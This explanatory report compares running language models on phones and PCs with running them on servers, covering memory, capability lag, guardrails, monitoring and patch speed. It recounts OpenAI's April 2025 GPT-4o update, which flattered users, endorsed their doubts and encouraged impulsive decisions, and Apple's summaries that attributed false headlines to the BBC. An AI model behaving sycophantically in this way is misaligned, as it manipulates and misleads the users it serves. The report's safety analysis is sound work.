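# Safety tradeoffs of running language models on personal devices instead of servers

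## Where a language model can run and who controls it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a letter and an instruction to summarize it, the program calculates which word (or piece of a word) is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the summary is complete. The program's code is fairly short. Most of what makes one model better than another is in its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer produced by training the program on enormous amounts of text. "Parameters" means nearly the same thing and is used mostly to describe a model's size. A 3-billion-parameter model, for example, has three billion of these numbers. "Inference" means running a trained model to produce an answer.

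Training a language model takes a data center and a lot of money, but running one takes only enough memory to hold its weights and a chip that can multiply them quickly. The weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model, copy it, or train it further to change its behavior. The developer has no practical way to stop them. Many developers therefore keep their weights on servers they control. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families.

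Memory limits which models a personal device can run. If each weight takes 16 bits (two bytes), a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 gigabytes, which is most of the memory in many phones. Quantization reduces this by converting the weights to lower-bit representations (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey*). At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs 1.5 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Janapa Reddi, in *Generative AI at the Edge*, estimates that models of 1 to 10 billion parameters need roughly 2 to 20 gigabytes, small enough for an expensive phone or a single graphics card. Models above 100 billion parameters need more than about 200 gigabytes and stay in data centers.

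The largest models can't run on a phone, so a user who wants one has to send text to somebody's server. Where inference happens also affects who can read that text, who can repair the model, and who can get a copy of it.

### Four arrangements

- A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and the user reaches it over the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way.
- A vendor-managed local model runs on the user's own device, where the maker of the phone, computer or browser installs and updates it. Apple's on-device models are an example, and so is Google's Gemini Nano.
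- A user-installed model is one whose weights the user downloads and runs with software of their choice. A typical case is Gemma or Qwen in Ollama, a free program that fetches open-weight models and runs them on a home computer.
- Private cloud inference also uses servers, but the operator designs them so that it cannot read or keep the request. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the example here.

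Suppose someone gets a three-page hospital letter full of test results and abbreviations and asks a language model to summarize it. Where the model runs and who controls it determine what happens to the letter.

| | Who holds the weights | Who can read the letter | Filters | Logs | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | The user and the provider | The provider's, on its servers | The conversation, under the provider's retention rules | The provider |
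| Vendor-managed local model | The vendor, with a copy on every device | The user, and any app that has the letter open | The vendor's, on the device | Whatever the app keeps | The vendor, by update; the user, in settings |
| User-installed model | The user, and everyone else who downloaded them | The user | None beyond the model's own training, unless the user adds one | Whatever the software saves to the user's disk | The user |
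| Private cloud inference | The operator | The user; by design, not the operator | The operator's, on its servers | By design, no copy of the letter | The operator |

With a hosted model, the app encrypts the letter before sending it over the internet, but the provider's servers have to decrypt it because ordinary inference works on readable text. The provider then has a copy. It can run the letter and the summary through a guardrail model, a small separate model that screens requests or answers for harmful content. It can also save the conversation to the user's account or have an employee read a conversation that software has flagged. How long the text stays depends on the provider's rules and the user's settings, and the user mostly has to trust the provider to follow them. An advantage of hosting is that if the model turns out to drop the word "not" from test results, the provider can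 replace it on its own servers, and every user gets the replacement with their next request.

On a recent phone, text given to a language model may never leave the device. Android keeps Gemini Nano in a system app called AICore, which runs the model locally, according to jetstream.blog's *What Is Android AICore (Gemini Nano)?* Other apps can use the model for ready-made tasks such as summarization, according to *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025). If the text stays on the phone, any filter has to run there too. Apple mentioned guardrail models specific to each language when it described the third generation of its models in June 2026. The vendor doesn't learn what such a filter blocked unless it has built in some kind of reporting.

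An app that asks the phone's model to summarize a letter already has the letter in its own memory, and it can store the letter or send it elsewhere. The app's developer may not use the phone's model at all. Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* says that one programming framework now covers both Apple's on-device model and hosted models like Claude and Gemini, and that an app can swap models in the middle of a session. The same button could therefore send the letter to the phone's model on one tap and to a hosted model on the next. The phone's own privacy claims aren't enough to establish where the letter goes, so a user who cares about this has to find out what the particular app does.

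When a user runs a downloaded model in Ollama, no company handles the request. If the user asks the model to summarize a letter, the letter and any record of the conversation stay on the computer. The developer trained some refusals into the model before publishing it, but nothing outside the model checks the request, and the user is free to train it further. If the model summarizes letters badly, it will keep doing so until the user deletes it or replaces it with a better one.

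Private cloud inference separates control of the model from access to user data, which the other arrangements keep together. Apple holds the weights of its server models and can change or withdraw them, as a hosted provider can. Yet Apple says that these servers never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. Under this arrangement, guardrail models can still screen a request while the server processes it, but people can't review old conversations later. Apple's most capable server model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, under what Apple describes as the same guarantees. Whether outsiders can check these guarantees depends on how Apple built the servers.

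### Two meanings of "local"

The two local arrangements are roughly alike for privacy, since the text can stay on the device in both, but they differ greatly in who controls the model. People often overlook this difference when they talk about local models.

A phone maker can still update the model on a user's phone. When Google improves Gemini Nano, AICore downloads the new version, and jetstream.blog reports that the app keeps the old and new data side by side for up to three days after an update so that the model works reliably. Chang and colleagues report that Google first tests each version in every supported language, using human raters and other language models. Where the results call for it, Google trains a small adapter, an extra set of weights that adjusts the main model for one task, such as proofreading. Google therefore decides what the model does, even though the user owns the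 phone. However, a phone that is switched off or offline keeps its old model until it reconnects, and an old phone may stop getting new versions altogether.

The publisher of downloadable weights can post a better version, ask people to switch, and take the old file down from its own page. It cannot change or delete the copies that people already have, and they can pass those copies on.

Google's line-up shows that control over a model doesn't depend on the model itself. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, says that Gemma 4, which anyone can download under a permissive Apache license, is also the base for Gemini Nano 4. Google therefore controls the weights on one device but not the closely related weights on another. Some cases fall in between. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, reports that Google has also adapted a small Gemma 4 model to the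 chip in its Pixel phones so that developers can build apps around it. If a developer ships the weights inside an app, that developer controls how they are updated, and may be a large bank or one person working in their spare time.

### How many devices carry a model

The public figures count different things, and few of them count use.

The best figure for Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, is for phones sold. Counterpoint Research's *Apple Has Shipped Over 450 million Apple Intelligence-Capable iPhones* (2026) covers shipments through March 2026. Some of those phones are now broken or unused, and the figure leaves out iPads and Macs. For scale, AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026) gives the number of Apple devices of every kind in use as of November. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said in January that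 most people with an enabled iPhone were using Apple Intelligence, but 9to5Mac (2026) noted that he didn't say what counts as using it. Since Apple Intelligence also includes models that run on servers, none of this shows how many requests are processed on the phone.

McCullough put the number of Android devices with Gemini Nano at over 140 million in April 2026. Android has more than three billion users, according to Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each* (2026), so that is about one device for every twenty users. The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, is much rarer. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) found seven phone models on Google's official list for it in late August, all new and expensive.

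Chrome probably matters more than Android here. Chen and Iyengar (2025), in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, call the browser the widest-reaching deployment of Gemini Nano. They report "hundreds of millions of devices" across the three products in their title but give no separate number for Chrome. Chrome has over three billion users, so the deployment could grow much larger. Google has since made the model easier to reach by declaring the interface that websites use to send it prompts stable in Chrome 148 (Google, 2026). The browser manages the model and shares one copy among all the sites that use it.

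Copilot+ PCs are the hardest to count, partly because the name is being dropped. Microsoft introduced it in 2024 for Windows computers with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and a chip section for AI work that manages 40 trillion operations a second. By September 2026 Microsoft and the chipmaker Qualcomm had stopped using the name for new devices while keeping the features, according to TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026). Early sales were poor. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* cites an estimate by the research firm IDC of 2.3% of Windows machines sold in the first quarter of 2025. The hardware spread anyway, because people replacing an old laptop got it whether they wanted it or not. By June 2026 Windows Latest (2026) reported that almost every new Windows laptop qualified. That seems slightly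 too strong, as TechSpot notes that some of Microsoft's latest Surface models have only 8 gigabytes of memory. Counterpoint Research forecast that computers in roughly this class, apparently including Macs, would make up about 59% of worldwide shipments in 2026, up from 39% in 2025. Machines that meet the standard are very likely still a minority of the 1.6 billion Windows devices that Windows Latest (2026) reported in April.

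Hosted models do not require such hardware on the user's device. Google's hosted Gemini app works on phones that cannot run Gemini Nano, and 9to5Google (2026) reported that this app alone passed one billion monthly users in August 2026.

### Five questions for the cases

The same five questions apply to every deployment and incident in the sections that follow.

- How capable is the model? A summary that gets a dosage wrong can hurt someone even if nobody else ever reads the letter. Small devices make this worse. Google now offers a model called Gemma 197M, tiny even by phone standards, which can take over tasks like summarizing so that they work on a broader range of devices.
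- Who would notice misuse? Provider monitoring means that a provider reviews accounts and requests on its servers to find and stop abuse. It only works if the requests reach those servers and the provider can read them. The access that lets a provider catch someone writing scam messages also lets it read the medical letter, so this question and the one about privacy pull against each other.
- Can anyone correct the model, or take it back? A patch is an update that corrects a fault in software or in a model already in use. A recall withdraws the model so that nobody can use it any more. Both need a channel to every running copy.
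- Who can copy the weights? For an open-weight model the developer has already answered this. For the others the worry is weight extraction, which means obtaining a usable copy of weights that the developer did not publish, and a model on a phone is physically in the hands of whoever might want to try. Keeping the weights on a server doesn't rule out imitation, because of distillation: training one model on another's answers so that it acquires similar abilities. Developers use distillation themselves to make small models out of large ones.
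- Who can read what the user types? The provider is the obvious candidate, but local inference doesn't bring the list down to zero. Xu and colleagues argue that phones are easier to attack than desktops or servers because they have fewer resources to spend on security, and a phone usually holds its owner's messages, contacts and location history as well as the letter.

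## Apple's phone models and the limits of small hardware

A phone's small memory makes its language model less capable, to a degree that depends on the task. In June 2026, Apple announced five models it had developed with Google, and it split the work between devices and servers.

Two of the five Apple Foundation Models (AFM) run on the user's device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced, which produces Siri's new voices and handles dictation, has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The other three models run on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. AFM 3 Cloud is the general-purpose server model, a related model generates and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles complex reasoning and tasks that require operating other software.

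Not every phone with Apple Intelligence gets the larger on-device model. According to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, that model runs on phones with 12 GB of memory, while less powerful devices use the smaller Core model.

### How much memory a model needs

To get the size of a model's weights in bytes, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per weight and divide by 8.

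| Parameters | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Where they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2 | 0.75 GB | A recent phone's memory |
| 20 billion | 2 | 5 GB | A phone's storage, but not comfortably its memory |
| 40 billion | 4 | 20 GB | A gaming graphics card with 32 GB |
| 120 billion | 4 | 60 GB | A laptop with 128 GB |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Servers |

The trillion-parameter model would need 16 of those gaming cards for its weights alone.

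A 2-bit weight can take only four values, and rounding a finished model that coarsely would normally damage it. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), which describes the previous generation, says that Apple trained its 3-billion-parameter device model for 2-bit weights from the start. This technique, called quantization-aware training, rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to compensate for the rounding.

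For a fixed amount of memory, a bigger model compressed harder usually performs better than a smaller model compressed less. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Intelligence per Watt* using SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (7 GB) got 49.0% right, and a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family at 16 bits (8 GB) got 48.5%. They didn't test anything below 4 bits, so their result doesn't show how well the rule holds at the 2 bits Apple uses.

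Besides its weights, a model has to keep in memory a cache of intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) it has read or written. The cache grows with the length of the text, so long documents and long reasoning leave less room for the weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked out a memory budget for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB. It set aside 6.6 GiB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other overhead (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB), which leaves room for roughly 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Models that reason at length before answering can write 20,000 tokens, and the cache then takes about 15 GiB. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that fits has about 25 billion parameters.

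### How Core Advanced runs from flash storage

On a phone with 12 GB of memory, the 5 GB that Core Advanced takes up would leave too little for the operating system and the user's apps. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, the slower, permanent storage that also holds photos. Most of the model's weights belong to "experts", blocks that the model can use or leave out. For each request, the phone does the following:

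1. A small network reads the request and selects a set of experts that suit it.
2. The phone copies those experts from flash into working memory.
3. It combines them with "shared" experts, which the model uses for every request. The result is an ordinary small model with 1 to 4 billion parameters.
4. This small model writes the answer, one token at a time.
5. Every so often the network selects again, and the phone swaps experts if the selection has changed.

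Using only some of the experts is an old idea, and many large server models do it. They usually select experts separately for each token, which works when all the experts are already in fast memory. Flash storage is too slow for this. Suppose a phone can read 2 GB a second from flash and a set of experts takes up 0.5 GB. Loading the set once would add a quarter of a second, which few people would notice, but loading a new set for each token of a 200-token answer would add 50 seconds.

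Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each feature, rather than adjusting it to how hard each request looks. Its voice and dictation results come from the model running with 1 billion active parameters.

Epoch AI notes that models which use only some of their weights at a time perform better than ordinary models with the same number of active parameters, but worse than ordinary models with the same total number. Core Advanced should therefore be better than an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model and worse than an ordinary 20-billion-parameter one.

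There is little evidence on the method from outside Apple so far. *Paging the Experts* (2026) reports running a model of this general type from flash storage on one iPhone, so the approach works outside Apple. But the test didn't compare the quality of the model's answers with that of smaller models that fit entirely in memory, which would show whether the extra parameters are worth the trouble.

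*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) has the best measurements of Apple's own model. Apple's license forbids reverse engineering, so Simon recorded what the model read from disk and how much memory and power it used, without opening it, on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. The expert file was 4.95 GB, or 1.98 bits for each of 20 billion parameters, so the model almost certainly uses 2-bit weights, like its predecessor.

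Shortly after a long request, the whole system was using 2.0 GiB of memory, while a comparable open model of conventional design needed about 15 GiB. Apple's main model used 1.3 GiB, and two guardrail models used the remaining 0.7 GiB. The main model's share is consistent with its 4 billion active parameters, which need 1 GB at 2 bits each, plus some memory for the cache and supporting parts.

Simon also gave Apple's model and three others the same 20 math problems. Apple's model used about a third as much energy as the best open model, but it scored lowest. The test was small, and results on a phone may differ from those on a Mac. Still, Apple advises against using the model for math.

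### What Apple tells developers to avoid

According to Simon, Apple's developer guide recommends the device model for jobs like summarizing, extracting names and dates, classifying text, and writing dialog for games. It also lists basic math, code and logical reasoning as "capabilities to avoid". In 2025, Apple similarly told developers not to use the 3-billion-parameter model as a calculator and to split complex reasoning into simpler steps. For anything that needs more reasoning or a longer text, Apple's *Foundation Models* page points developers to Private Cloud Compute or another company's server model.

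A June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, gives the device model's limit as 4K tokens, or around 3,000 English words. The instructions and the answer usually have to fit within that limit too. That is enough room for a three-page hospital letter but not for a patient's full record. An app would have to give the model the record in pieces, and the model could miss a connection between page 2 and page 40.

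This advice is for developers, and most users will never see it. Suppose the hospital letter says to take two 500 mg tablets three times a day. Summarizing that instruction is on the recommended list, but calculating the total daily dose is arithmetic, which is on the other list. Both requests look like the same kind of question to the person typing. Simon notes that an app has to choose the server model itself, so the dose question will reach a stronger model only if the developer anticipated it.

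It would help to know how much worse the phone's answers are than the server's, but Apple's published scores don't cover this. They compare each model with the one it replaced:

- Human graders preferred the new Core to Apple (2025)'s version on 45.6% of text prompts and the old one on 23.3%. On the rest they had no preference.
- They preferred the new AFM 3 Cloud to its predecessor on 64.7% of prompts and the old one on 8.7%.
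- Core Advanced has scores for voice and dictation only. For dictation, graders preferred it to the older system by 44.7% to 17.6%.

The server model's lead over its predecessor was much larger than the phone model's. That suggests the gap between Apple's phone and server models grew in 2026, though preference votes are a poor measure of this, and the graders worked for Apple. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* notes that Apple had published no benchmark results for these models but had promised some for later in the year. In late October, Simon still found no model card for Core Advanced, the document where a developer normally describes a model and its test results.

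### How far personal hardware lags behind

Researchers have measured the gap for other models, and their answers range from a few months to several years.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is one of the shorter ones. Using data up to August 2025, it found that the best open model that fits on a single top gaming card matches the best model in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It fitted a straight line to each group's best scores over time and measured the average distance between the lines. The lag was between 6 and 8 months on three of its four measures and 12.4 months on the fourth, LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The longer lag on human votes fits that warning.

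Epoch AI's data also include a model small enough for a phone, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B from August 2025, which would need 2 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. It scored 61% on a test of graduate-level science questions, a score leading hosted models had reached about 11 months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, it scored 52%, which hosted models had passed by February 2024, some 17 months earlier. This is only one model, but it shows how much the measured lag behind hosted models depends on the test.

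*Intelligence per Watt* looks much more favorable to local models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave about a million questions to more than 20 open models that each use at most 20 billion parameters at a time. Roughly half the questions were prompts people had typed into ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning problems. When a question had a known answer, they checked the models' replies against it. For chat, another language model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a tie counted as a success. They report that local models could handle 88.7% of the questions.

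That number counts a question as handled if any of the 20-odd models got it right, but a user doesn't know in advance which one will. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, handled 71.3%, but running it locally requires a computer like the 128 GB Mac in the study. On a sample of the questions, a 4-billion-parameter model running at 4 bits on an iPhone 16 Pro got 38% right and took 37 seconds per question. At the same precision on the Mac, it got 44.5% right and took 3.5 seconds per question. The researchers attribute the lower score on the phone to its compression method and limited memory.

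The standard for chat, Qwen3-235B, was also weaker than the best model available. It scored 70.0% on the reasoning problems, while GPT-5 scored 82.9%. The study leaves out much of what people now do with these models. It used only text and excluded non-English chats and anything over 32,000 characters. Its main results cover single questions without follow-ups. The study also included 245 longer tasks in which a model uses tools, but these compared the same models on a Mac and on servers, so they test the hardware and reveal little about how small models compare with large ones.

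Others are more pessimistic. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in July 2026 that personal hardware trails data centers by years. Goedecke argues that all the leading models, including open ones, are far too large to run on anything but a cluster of data-center chips. He grants that a laptop might match one of today's leading models in a year, but expects people to find that model too weak to bother with by then.

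| Estimate | Hardware | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to August 2025 | One gaming card, 32 GB | Best model of any kind | 6 to 12 months behind |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, best of 20+ models | Up to a 128 GB Mac | Known answers, or Qwen3-235B for chat | 88.7% of questions |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, best single model | A 128 GB Mac | The same | 71.3% of questions |
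| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, phone test | iPhone 16 Pro, 8 GB | The same, on a sample | 38% of questions |

These estimates disagree less than they seem to, partly because most everyday requests are easy. If someone asks for a politer version of an email, a two-year-old model may do it about as well as the newest one, and a judge comparing the two will call it a tie. A small model can therefore be years behind on hard problems and still match a large one on most of what people type. The hardware also differs, since a phone has perhaps a tenth of the memory of the machines used for the more optimistic estimates. A lag of years seems about right for difficult work on a phone, but too pessimistic for a good gaming graphics card.

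Epoch AI has a newer figure, though it measures something slightly different. It found that since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. This covers open models of any size, including ones that need a rack of servers, so the lag for models that run on home hardware must be longer. The gap may also widen. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that the American closed labs will pull clearly ahead, despite strong recent open models.

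### Less help for someone planning harm

One safety advantage of small models is that they can't help much with a serious attack, even without filters or monitoring. For example, someone who wants to write malware will get little help from a phone model whose maker advises against using it for code.

Unfortunately, the limit keeps rising. In the *Intelligence per Watt* tests, the best local model of 2023 handled 23.2% of the questions, the best of 2024 handled 48.7%, and the best of 2025 handled 71.3%. Better chips had little effect on how many questions a model got right. *The Hardware Stood Still* reports a calculation by Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the most expensive MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB of memory, but the best open model that fits on it rose from 10 to 47 on a widely used index. Delangue's company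 benefits from interest in open models, but the trend matches the other data. A laptop bought in 2024 can therefore do far more today than when it was new, once its owner downloads a newer model.

For misuse, a model's absolute ability matters more than its rank. If the best hosted model can find and exploit serious software flaws today, a model that trails it by a year will be able to do so in a year, even if hosted models have improved further by then. Epoch AI estimated the delay for this skill in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). So after a dangerous ability appears in hosted models, defenders have roughly half a year before it appears in a model that anyone can download.

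Defenders have somewhat longer before a large open model runs on a home computer, but the extra time helps less than it seems to, because an attacker who has the weights can rent servers to run the model. A criminal group or a government can easily afford that. The small memory of personal devices mostly holds back people with little money or skill. That is still useful because there are many more of them, but hardware limits can't be relied on to contain the most capable attackers.

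### More mistakes and less room for safeguards

Ordinary users face a different risk, that of wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured 75.6% accuracy for a 14-billion-parameter model and 87.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best hosted model they tested. The smaller model therefore gave about twice as many wrong answers, and even it is too large for most phones. Compression added about 2.5 percentage points to the error rate each time it halved the bits per weight, from 16 to 8 and then to 4.

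Those tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether compression also weakens a model's refusals. It could, because what a model learned about refusing harmful requests is in the same weights as everything else it learned, and rounding changes all of them. A compressed model could lose little accuracy and still refuse less reliably, so a developer who tests only the 16-bit version hasn't tested the 4-bit file people run. This is probably less of a worry for Apple, which trains its models for the compressed form and controls the version it ships. It matters more for downloaded models, since someone other than the developer often makes the compressed copies.

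A guardrail model can catch some of what the main model should have refused, but it needs memory too. The two that Simon found on his Mac have about 300 million parameters each. Going by their names, one classifies requests as safe or unsafe and the other also checks images. The system log also has references to a list of forbidden output tokens and settings for checking answers. Together the two models have 3% as many parameters as the main model, but they take up 0.7 GiB, about a third of the memory in use. One reason may be that Apple compresses them less. If all of that memory held weights, each weight would take about 10 bits, though the process must hold other data as well.

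Servers can run much larger filters than phones can. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *MoGU_V2* that Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model, has billions of parameters and takes a lot of computing power to run. A guardrail with 2 billion parameters at 4 bits would need 1 GB of memory, while the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model at 2 bits take only 0.75 GB. Few phone makers would accept a filter that takes more memory than the model it protects.

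Du and colleagues propose building the protection into the model instead. They make two variants, one tuned to be helpful and the other tuned to refuse. Small added networks called routers use the model's internal state as it begins to answer to set the weight of each variant, favoring the helpful one for harmless requests and the refusing one for malicious requests. On models designed for devices, this added fewer than 30 million parameters, a twentieth of the combined total in Apple's two guardrail models. It improved a score for harmful answers by 0.62 on average without making the models less useful. This suggests that small models have room for better protection without using much more memory. However, an average improvement doesn't show how safe any of the models ended up, and Du and colleagues tested their own defense.

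Apple's guardrails run as a separate process with their own files, so Apple can update them without touching the main model, as Simon points out. Protection built into the weights takes less computation to run, but the developer has to retrain and retest the model to improve it. The benefit of a separate filter also depends on how quickly the company notices problems, which are harder to spot when requests stay on the phone.

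## How quickly Apple and OpenAI could correct a faulty model

In early 2025, Apple withdrew a language-model feature from people's phones because it had attributed false headlines to the BBC. OpenAI also withdrew a ChatGPT update from its own servers in early 2025, because the update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The dates are public in both cases, and comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much longer a fix takes on a device, and why.

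### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple's notification summaries condense several alerts into a line or two on the lock screen. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, understood that Apple's 3-billion-parameter model generates these summaries on the phone.

The feature reached British iPhones in the second week of December 2024. Within days it produced a summary of BBC News alerts that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the murder of an American health insurance executive, had not shot himself. The other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment. The feature had made a similar error in November, when it summarized New York Times alerts as "Netanyahu arrested" although the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant.

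More false alerts followed on January 3, 2025. One said the darts player Luke Littler had won a world championship final he hadn't played yet. Apple then acknowledged the problem for the first time. It promised an update "in the coming weeks", according to Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025). The update was only meant to make it clearer which text came from AI, and Apple said it had no plans to suspend the summaries. Press groups said this wasn't enough.

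On January 16 Apple switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in a beta (test version) of iOS 18.3, the next update to the iPhone's operating system. Few people run betas, and AP noted that everyone else usually gets the same changes several weeks later. This time the wait was shorter because the public version also came out in January, according to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*. The fix therefore became available to ordinary users five to seven weeks after the BBC complained.

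Suspending news summaries didn't repair the model, which kept summarizing alerts from other apps. News summaries returned in a beta of iOS 26 in July 2025 and in the public version that September, eight months after the suspension. Apple said it had improved them. It also put them in italics, labeled them as AI summaries and let users choose which categories of app to summarize, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Apple evidently expected errors to continue, since it showed anyone who turned on the news category a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

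### The GPT-4o rollback

GPT-4o was the model behind most ChatGPT conversations in early 2025. In April, OpenAI gave it an update that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, the new version endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

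- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- Sunday, April 27: After two days of watching usage and user feedback, OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. This removed much of the problem within hours.
- Monday, April 28: OpenAI began putting the previous version back, which took about 24 hours.

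OpenAI had restored the old version for free users by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| | Apple's news summaries | OpenAI's GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Company learns of the fault | By December 14, 2024 | By April 27, 2025 |
| First partial fix | None | New system prompt, the same night |
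| Fault withdrawn | January 16 in the beta; by January 31 for the public | April 28 to 29 |
| Time from notice to public withdrawal | 5 to 7 weeks | About 2 days |
| What users had to do | Install an update | Nothing |

The server fault probably reached far more people than the one on Apple's devices. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Some of them won't have opened it during the roughly five days the update was live, but the flattering version very likely reached hundreds of millions. Apple's summaries ran only on the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 family and some iPads and Macs. Nobody outside Apple knows how many of those devices showed a false headline.

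Running the model on the device explains only part of the difference. Apple said nothing for about three weeks and then spent another ten days planning a label, and it could have been just as slow with a model on a server. OpenAI also had an easier job because it could go back to a previous version that people liked. Apple's feature was new, so its only fallback was to remove the summaries. Because the model ran on devices, Apple's fix also had to wait for a public release and then for each owner to install it.

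Security researchers reported a weakness in Apple's on-device model on October 15, 2025, according to The Register (2026). Apple addressed it 160 days later in iOS 26.4, which it released on March 24, 2026.

### Report, repair, release, installation

A fix for a model on a device goes through four stages, and each of them tends to be slower than on a server.

OpenAI could look for faults in usage across its whole service, while Apple mostly depends on people to report them. An iPhone user can report a bad summary from the phone, but Apple hadn't disclosed how many reports it received. The errors are also hard to count. As the BBC pointed out, each phone summarizes its own mix of alerts, so most summaries are probably unique. Two people can get the same story from the same news app, and only one of them might see a false summary. The Littler error came to light because a BBC employee happened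 to receive it, but no news organization will complain about a bad summary of a personal text message.

To repair the model, engineers first try to reproduce the fault, which is difficult because the text that caused it is on somebody's phone. They can then retrain the model, change its instructions, add a filter or switch the feature off. Switching it off is usually quickest, since a retrained model has to fit in the same memory as the old one and work on every chip the company supports.

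The third stage is release. Apple suspended news summaries through an update to the whole operating system, which also included many unrelated changes. A bad operating system update can stop phones from making calls, so vendors have good reason to test for weeks, even if the change to the AI feature is tiny.

A server fix is finished at this point, but a device fix still depends on millions of owners installing it, and they may have automatic updates turned off, no free storage, or a phone they no longer use.

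### How fast phones get updates

The newest iPhone figures come from TelemetryDeck, which collects usage statistics for app developers. On December 3, 2026, iOS 27 was on 60.7% of devices, iOS 26 on 32.3% and iOS 18 on 5.4% (Vaculík, 2026, *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*). If Apple had shipped a fix only in iOS 27, almost four in ten devices would still have lacked it.

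Almost nine months after Apple released iOS 26 in September 2025, about one in five iPhones still didn't have it. Apple's figures from June 2026 show it on 79% of all iPhones and 86% of those introduced in the previous four years, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026).

Smaller updates are a better guide because they deliver most fixes. They also spread faster. iOS 26.5, released on May 11, 2026, was on more than 47% of devices by the end of that month and eventually reached almost 80%, according to TelemetryDeck's *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026). iOS 26.6, released on July 27, passed 60% around the beginning of September. At those rates, about half of the devices that still lack an update install it every three to four weeks. The rate is probably a bit faster for phones that can run Apple Intelligence, because they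 are fairly new and newer phones get updates sooner.

Adoption of new versions looks much slower on Android. *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Android 17, released in June 2026, was on 1% of active devices in October. Android 16 was on 25.4%, and 43.6% of devices ran Android 13 or older. These figures are of little use for judging how quickly Google could correct Gemini Nano, because Google updates it separately from Android. They matter for repairs that require a change to the operating system itself.

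### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are made up, though the installation rate is close to the iPhone figures. Suppose a fault affects 100 million devices. The vendor takes 30 days to release a fix, and half of the remaining devices then install it every 20 days.

| Days since the fault appeared | Devices that still have it |
|---|---|
| 30 | 100 million |
| 50 | 50 million |
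| 70 | 25 million |
| 90 | 12.5 million |
| 130 | 3.1 million |

Half of the devices have the fix 20 days after its release, but the average wait is longer because some owners take months to install it. The number of devices without the fix halves every 20 days, so the average wait is 20 days divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693), or 29 days. Including the 30 days before release, the average device is exposed for about 59 days.

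If the same model ran on a server and the provider rolled it back after 3 days, everyone would be exposed for 3 days. In total, the device fault causes 5.9 billion device-days of exposure, about 20 times the 300 million caused by the server fault.

Even if the vendor released its fix on day 3, the average exposure would be 32 days, almost all of it spent waiting for people to install the update. With the slower release, the average is 59 days, and it rises to about 90 over the first year if one in ten devices never installs the fix.

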